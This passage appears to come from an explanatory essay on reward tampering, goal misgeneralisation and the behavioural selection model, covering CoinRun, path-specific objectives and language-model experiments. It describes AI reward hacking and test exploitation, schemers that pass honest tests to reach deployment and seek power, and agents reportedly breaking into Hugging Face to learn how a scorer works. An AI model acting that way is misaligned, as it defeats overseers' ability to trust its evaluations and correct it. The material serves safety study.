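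Both results require that the program affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. For example, if other agents could read the program, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

An agent can also falsify the reward program's inputs without changing the program. In another version of the grid, the program counts the diamonds in the agent's camera image, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. A possible remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the grid, since an agent that put the pictures there can know they aren't diamonds. This works only if the reward program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

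These remedies remove incentives to tamper with the reward, but they don't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. For example, a pupil who can't alter the school's records can still raise their score by learning test tricks.

An agent may need to find out how a scorer works before it can exploit it. METR reported in August 2026 that this seemed to be the main aim of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation.

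### Removing a path from the objective

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to pursue its reward without using a particular variable as a means. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a variable delicate if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say which of its values are good, as with a person's political beliefs.

Their method scores each action a as if the delicate variable Z had taken the value it would have had under a default action ā:

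$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

Here $Z_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on $a$, so the decision no longer affects the utility through $Z$. The agent may still change $Z$, but the effects of that change don't count toward its utility.

The school could treat test tricks as delicate and calculate the score the pupil would have got with their usual amount of tricks. The pupil's best choice is then S = 1 and C = 0, so f rises from 0.707 to 1. However, the school would have to know how many points came from tricks.

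Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and gets 10. With the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long path and gets 1.

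If the true reward also subtracts 11 for pushing someone into the river, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent still gets 1. With standing still as the base policy, f is −1 for the ordinary agent and 1 for the path-specific agent. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes that its objective gives it no reason to cause.

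They also simulated a system that recommends articles, treating the users' preferences as delicate. Compared with ordinary training, the path-specific objective reduced preference drift without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever the system showed them. Removing the incentive to change a variable makes an agent safe only if the variable is unlikely to change for the worse as a side effect.

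The method also needs a causal graph that includes the delicate variable, and a way to estimate how that variable would have behaved under the default action. When effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't provide this estimate, so the designer has to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

A designer could instead penalise the agent for any change in users' preferences. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that this would give a recommender a reason to stop people from developing new interests. A path-specific objective avoids this problem but gives the recommender no reason to break up an echo chamber.

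## Which proxies training leaves an agent pursuing

A control incentive follows from an objective that is already fixed. Engineers who train a neural network by reinforcement learning, however, choose the reward, and nobody chooses what the network will pursue afterwards. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its behaviour earns a high reward. Even if the training reward is exactly the true reward, R, the trained agent may act as if it were pursuing a proxy, P, that was correlated with R during training.

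### Why the reward can't separate two goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that goes to doors and an agent that goes to red things behave identically in these mazes. They behave differently only once a maze has blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

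Let θ stand for the numbers inside the network and π_θ for the behaviour they produce. Training looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[R(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

The network affects its reward only through its behaviour, so two networks that behave alike in every training situation earn the same reward. If the same actions are best under both P and R in those situations, f is 1 during training, though it may be different later.

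This can happen even when the training environment contains evidence about which goal is right. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp both press as often as they can, so they earn the same reward at the same moments.

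Something other than the reward must then determine which goal the agent ends up with. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect a network to learn a proxy more readily if it is simpler than the true reward, or if it gives frequent feedback when the true reward is rare. Ease of prediction also matters, because pursuing P takes less computation if the agent can tell at once whether an action raises P but needs a long calculation to tell whether it raises R.

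Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this last point with evolution. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain is a proxy that suits a limited agent, as novelty suited the bird. A larger network may be less likely to adopt such a proxy, because it can predict the true reward directly.

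These advantages compete with the reward the agent loses when the goals disagree. For example, suppose an agent that pursues R scores 0.02 less on ordinary levels of a game because it has to look for its target first, while an agent that pursues P scores 0.4 less on levels where the two goals disagree. If a share α of the levels are of the second kind, P earns more in training when

$$0.4\,\alpha < 0.02\,(1-\alpha)$$

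which means that α is below about 4.8 per cent. Halving the cost of looking for the target lowers the threshold to 2.4 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a few levels that separate the goals may not be enough.

### Goals that produce the reward and goals that need it

Hubinger and colleagues use causal graphs to describe how an agent with the wrong goal can still do well in training. In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the proxy produces the reward as a side effect. In their example, a robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor also leaves the floor clean. In *instrumental alignment*, the agent produces the reward as a means to the proxy. A robot that maximises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor if that is the easiest place to find dust.

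These are the same causal links as in the examples of the gardener's soil moisture and the tenant's thermometer, and different changes break them. If someone gives the sweeping robot a faster broom, it sweeps more and the floor gets cleaner. The robot fails if the broom is so dirty that sweeping no longer cleans, or if it finds a way to sweep more that undoes the cleaning, as when Hubinger and colleagues' robot scatters the dust back onto the floor so that it can sweep again.

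The vacuuming robot fails as soon as it finds an easier source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant. It would also stop cleaning if the dust from the floor went into a bin in the wall instead of its own bag. The sweeping robot would keep cleaning in both cases, since it doesn't need the dust to go anywhere in particular.

More generally, some variable X must raise both the proxy and the reward during training. In side-effect alignment, X is the proxy, and in instrumental alignment, X is the reward. X can also be a third variable, such as studying in the exam example.

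An agent can also behave well because it is mistaken, which Hubinger and colleagues call *suboptimality alignment*. They imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that it destroys the dirt it removes. The robot cleans well until it learns otherwise. Unlike the other two kinds, suboptimality alignment can fail without any change in the environment.

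Hubinger and colleagues focused mainly on networks that contain a goal and search internally for actions that achieve it, which they call mesa-optimisers. Koch and colleagues use a looser standard, by which an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. Their experiments therefore show what agents pursue in practice, but not whether a goal is stored anywhere in the network.

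### The CoinRun experiments

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later version of the paper, they call this *goal misgeneralisation*, to distinguish it from cases where an agent becomes incompetent in a new setting.

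The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. In training, moving right had led to the coin as a side effect, and placing the coin elsewhere broke that link.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. They compared it with a simple program that always moved right and jumped at random. They also tested ACE, an algorithm that explores the new levels without reward and forms two hypotheses about what the reward was for.

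| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin at the far right | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the right hypothesis | 71.70% |

The trained agent's success rate of 59 per cent does not show that it had partly learned to seek the coin, because the coin often lay on its way. Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.63 points may come only from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. If we take the program that always moves right as the base policy and the best ACE result as attainable, f for the trained agent is at most 0.22. ACE is the company Aligned AI's proprietary algorithm, so its results are harder for others to check.

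Koch and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When they made the wall at the end passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, even though this took it away from the position the critic rated highest. Apparently the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right. A single proxy may therefore not explain every part of an agent.

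### Colours, keys and chests

An agent can also learn a proxy based on colour rather than position. In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went to the star. However, a follow-up, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization*, finds that changing the random seed alone can change which goal an agent learns. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting state. Some unusual goals appeared in only about one agent in 500, so testing a few trained agents could miss them.

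In Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an extra key usually let the agent open an extra chest. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Keys do cause reward, but the size of the effect changed. In Mateusz's terms, this is an error of function, and a designer who checked only the direction of causation would miss it. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it found them more often than it opened chests.

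### How often the goals must disagree

A designer can make an agent less likely to adopt a proxy by including training situations where the proxy fails. Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of the training levels. As this share rose, the agent ran past the coin less often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2 per cent was enough to prevent the failure.

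*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead varied how far the coin could be from the end. When it appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Although the coin was always near the end in training, it was rarely exactly there, so an agent that only ran to the end would often have missed it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that too few such levels can leave room for the wrong goal. Suppose that the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and that the proxy and the true reward disagree on a share α of the training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, it may stop at this agent whenever

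$$\alpha \leq \varepsilon$$

After training, the goals may disagree more often. If they disagree on a share β of the levels, and the same agent can lose more than C on each of these by pursuing the proxy, it can lose more than βC on average. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.45 afterwards. The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent, since it assumes nothing about which goals a network learns most easily.

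They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese. In one maze the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and ordinary training taught the mouse to go to the corner rather than to the cheese, unless about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and moving it off the dish in about 1 per cent of levels was enough to stop the mouse going to the dish instead. In a version of Keys and Chests, the share needed was also about 10 per cent. A share that works in one environment may therefore be far too small in another.

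Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is how much less the agent earns on a level than the best policy would. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep giving it levels like that. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will earn within ε of the best policy for any mixture of the available levels.

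The strongest version of the method prevented the failure in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the true goal from the proxy, but it was given the best possible score on each level. When the program had to estimate that score in Keys and Chests, the strongest search method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs a simulator that can produce the unusual levels and a reward that is correct on them. Its main advantage over moving the coin by hand is that the designer doesn't need to know the proxy in advance.

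### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Sometimes the confusion arises before the agent starts training, when a reward function learned from people's comparisons rewards a feature that merely correlates with what they like. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) study this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

One study trained reward functions for simulated robots on comparisons of behaviour, then trained agents to maximise them. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons from the same distribution with very little error, yet the agents often did badly by the true reward. Optimisation led them into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features correlated with good behaviour, errors in the comparisons, and missing information about the robot's situation all made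 the problem worse.

Suppose people prefer a robot that feeds a patient without spilling, and every robot that succeeds in the recordings happens to move slowly. A reward function based on slowness would predict people's choices well, and testing it on more recordings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. But a robot that optimised it could earn the highest score by hardly moving. This robot would be pursuing the reward it received, whereas the CoinRun agent received the right reward and pursued something else.

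### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, extend this reasoning to AI systems that understand how their own training works. They propose that training favours patterns of computation that lead to behaviour which strengthens those same patterns. They call a pattern a *motivation* if it makes the system prefer actions that the system expects to bring about some outcome.

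Their main example is a coding agent. Its actions determine how many tests its code passes and what score it gets from a reward model, and its reward is the sum of the two. A pattern that leads to high reward gains influence over how the agent behaves in deployment, meaning its use after training. That influence then affects the long-term future. The main route through the graph is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term outcomes

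To judge a motivation, we find its aim on the graph and ask whether pursuing that aim would increase the motivation's influence. It can do so even if the aim isn't on the main route. Suppose an agent aims to increase the reward recorded in a log file. If it can edit the file, its real reward stays the same, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. If it can raise the recorded number only by passing tests, the motivation gains influence, because passing tests also raises its real reward.

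Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest reward in this simple model.

| Motivation | Aim | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Influence in deployment or something just before it, such as reward | Continues to do what training would reward |
| Scheming | A long-term outcome that influence in deployment would help to bring about | Tries to gain power when it has the chance |
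| A "kludge" of several motivations | A mixture of earlier steps, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble behaviour in training |

All three can produce the same behaviour in training, so developers can't tell them apart by reward. They might distinguish some of them with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour. An agent that seeks only reward would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then retrain it. A schemer would have a reason to refuse, because it wants to reach deployment.

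The motivation developers intend may earn less reward than any of these. If some tests contain mistakes, an agent that writes correct code will fail them, while an agent that seeks reward will write whatever passes. But training is limited, so the motivations a network is likely to have at the start also matter. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which confidence in a belief depends on its prior probability and the evidence.

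To illustrate how training can shift the balance between motivations, suppose each motivation's share of influence is proportional to its starting share times e^(λ × reward), where λ is the amount of training. Following instructions has a starting share of 90 per cent and a reward of 0.90, passing tests has a starting share of 9 per cent and a reward of 0.95, and seeking reward has a starting share of 1 per cent and a reward of 1.

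| λ | Following instructions | Passing tests | Seeking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 20 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 60 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

The numbers and the formula are only illustrative. Real motivations can combine, and a network may never try the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

A single general motivation might take fewer parameters to represent than many specific ones, which could give fitness-seeking and scheming larger starting shares. A specific habit needs less reasoning, which could favour a kludge. *Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, because reasoning about reward can improve on every task, while a habit that works only in coding gains nothing from the others. In the model, sufficiently varied training can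 make up for a very low starting probability of reward-seeking.

### Objections to the selection model

The number of long-term goals that could lead to scheming doesn't show that scheming is likely unless we also know how likely a neural network is to learn each one. A thousand goals that training almost never produces may together be less likely than one that it often produces. A reader raised this objection to the claim that scheming is likely because so many different goals could lead to it.

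Another objection is that motivations may depend on the order of events in training. If an agent tries cheating crudely early on and loses reward for it, it may never try a subtler cheat that would have earned reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a related effect, in which the strategies an agent happens to explore first shape what it finally learns. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their graph would help little if such effects dominated.

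The model also leaves out changes from a system reflecting on its own goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, concedes that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. It adds that ideas could spread between copies of a system through shared memory, much as human culture shapes what people want.

Developers also test systems before releasing them and change the training if they dislike the results. This selects against agents that fail an honest test, but it could also select for schemers that pass every test. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore don't claim that an agent will always end up with the motivation that earns the highest training reward.

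The model can also describe almost any behaviour because, as Mallen and Shlegeris note, we could represent any agent as a collection of motivations, each aimed at the action the agent takes in one context. The model gives firm predictions only if we limit how complicated such a collection can be or know which motivations a network learns easily. It is more useful for working out which tests would distinguish two motivations than for estimating how likely each one is.

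### Experiments on language models

Some recent experiments with language models have the same design as CoinRun. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models from several families on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every reward went to a correct answer, but a model could earn it either by working out the answer or by choosing the first option, and the models learned to choose the first option.

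The shift also affected questions from data that the models had never trained on. Further training without the bias reversed the shift, though unevenly. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can learn a proxy from entirely correct labels, but always putting the correct answer in the same place is an extreme case. The experiment provides little evidence about which of two goals a model would adopt if they favoured different answers in, for example, 5 per cent of its training questions.

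A designer may also be able to influence which of two correlated traits a model learns. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a method that adds an explicit request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. In one experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit. The method requires the designer to know which trait is unwanted.

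Mallen and Shlegeris discuss the same approach for reward hacking. If developers tell a model during training that it may exploit faulty tests, it is still following instructions when it does so. A model motivated to follow instructions therefore loses less reward. This changes what the model learns from exploiting the tests, but the tests remain faulty.

A model's motivations can also differ by context. Mallen and Shlegeris cite work by Anthropic on a model that pursued reward hacking in coding tasks but behaved as intended in ordinary conversation. Testing such a model only in conversation would give a misleading picture of its goals.

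### What a causal model does and doesn't settle

An agent that does well after many changes to its environment must know something about what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. If an agent has low regret across a large enough set of changes, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal graph of the variables that affect its utility.

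The proof recovers the graph from the points where the agent changes its mind. Take a simplified version of Ashton's dog, which earns 1 point for wearing a coat in the rain or leaving it off in the sun, and nothing otherwise. The dog can't see the weather or the barometer. Suppose it knows that someone will force it to rain with probability q, and that otherwise it will rain with the usual probability p. It should wear the coat when

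$$q + (1-q)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the dog starts to wear the coat at q = 0.375, we can work out that p, the chance of rain, is 0.2. If someone then sets the air pressure to high, the chance of rain falls to 0.1 and the switching point moves to 0.444. If someone sets only the barometer to high, the switching point stays at 0.375. We can therefore tell from the dog's choices that pressure affects the weather and the barometer doesn't. A dog that treated both changes alike would lose points under one of them.

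For an agent with no regret, Richens and Everitt prove that the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments. With a small amount of regret, the errors in the estimated probabilities grow roughly in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The changes include all mixtures of interventions on individual variables, and the agent's policy can depend on which change has taken place.
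- At least some changes to the environment alter which decision is best.
- The decision affects utility directly, with no other variable in between.

The last assumption holds for the coat, which doesn't change the weather. It fails for a tenant who turns on the heating to warm a room, because the temperature lies between the decision and the utility. The assumption also means that no agent covered by the theorem has a control incentive on an intermediate variable, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the agents most relevant to proxies, which raise their reward by changing something else first.

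Even without that restriction, a causal model wouldn't be enough to determine what an agent wants. Suppose one tenant wants a warm room and another wants a high thermometer reading, and both know exactly what affects the room's temperature and the reading. Both turn on the heating when that is the only option, but only the second would hold a lighter under the thermometer.

The theorem states what an agent must know to do well by a given utility. If an agent has low regret for the true reward under every change, its behaviour can't follow a proxy that would greatly reduce true reward under any of them. But an agent with equally low regret for the proxy would also have to know the causal graph, and that knowledge would help it find the potted plant when the floor was no longer the easiest source of dust.
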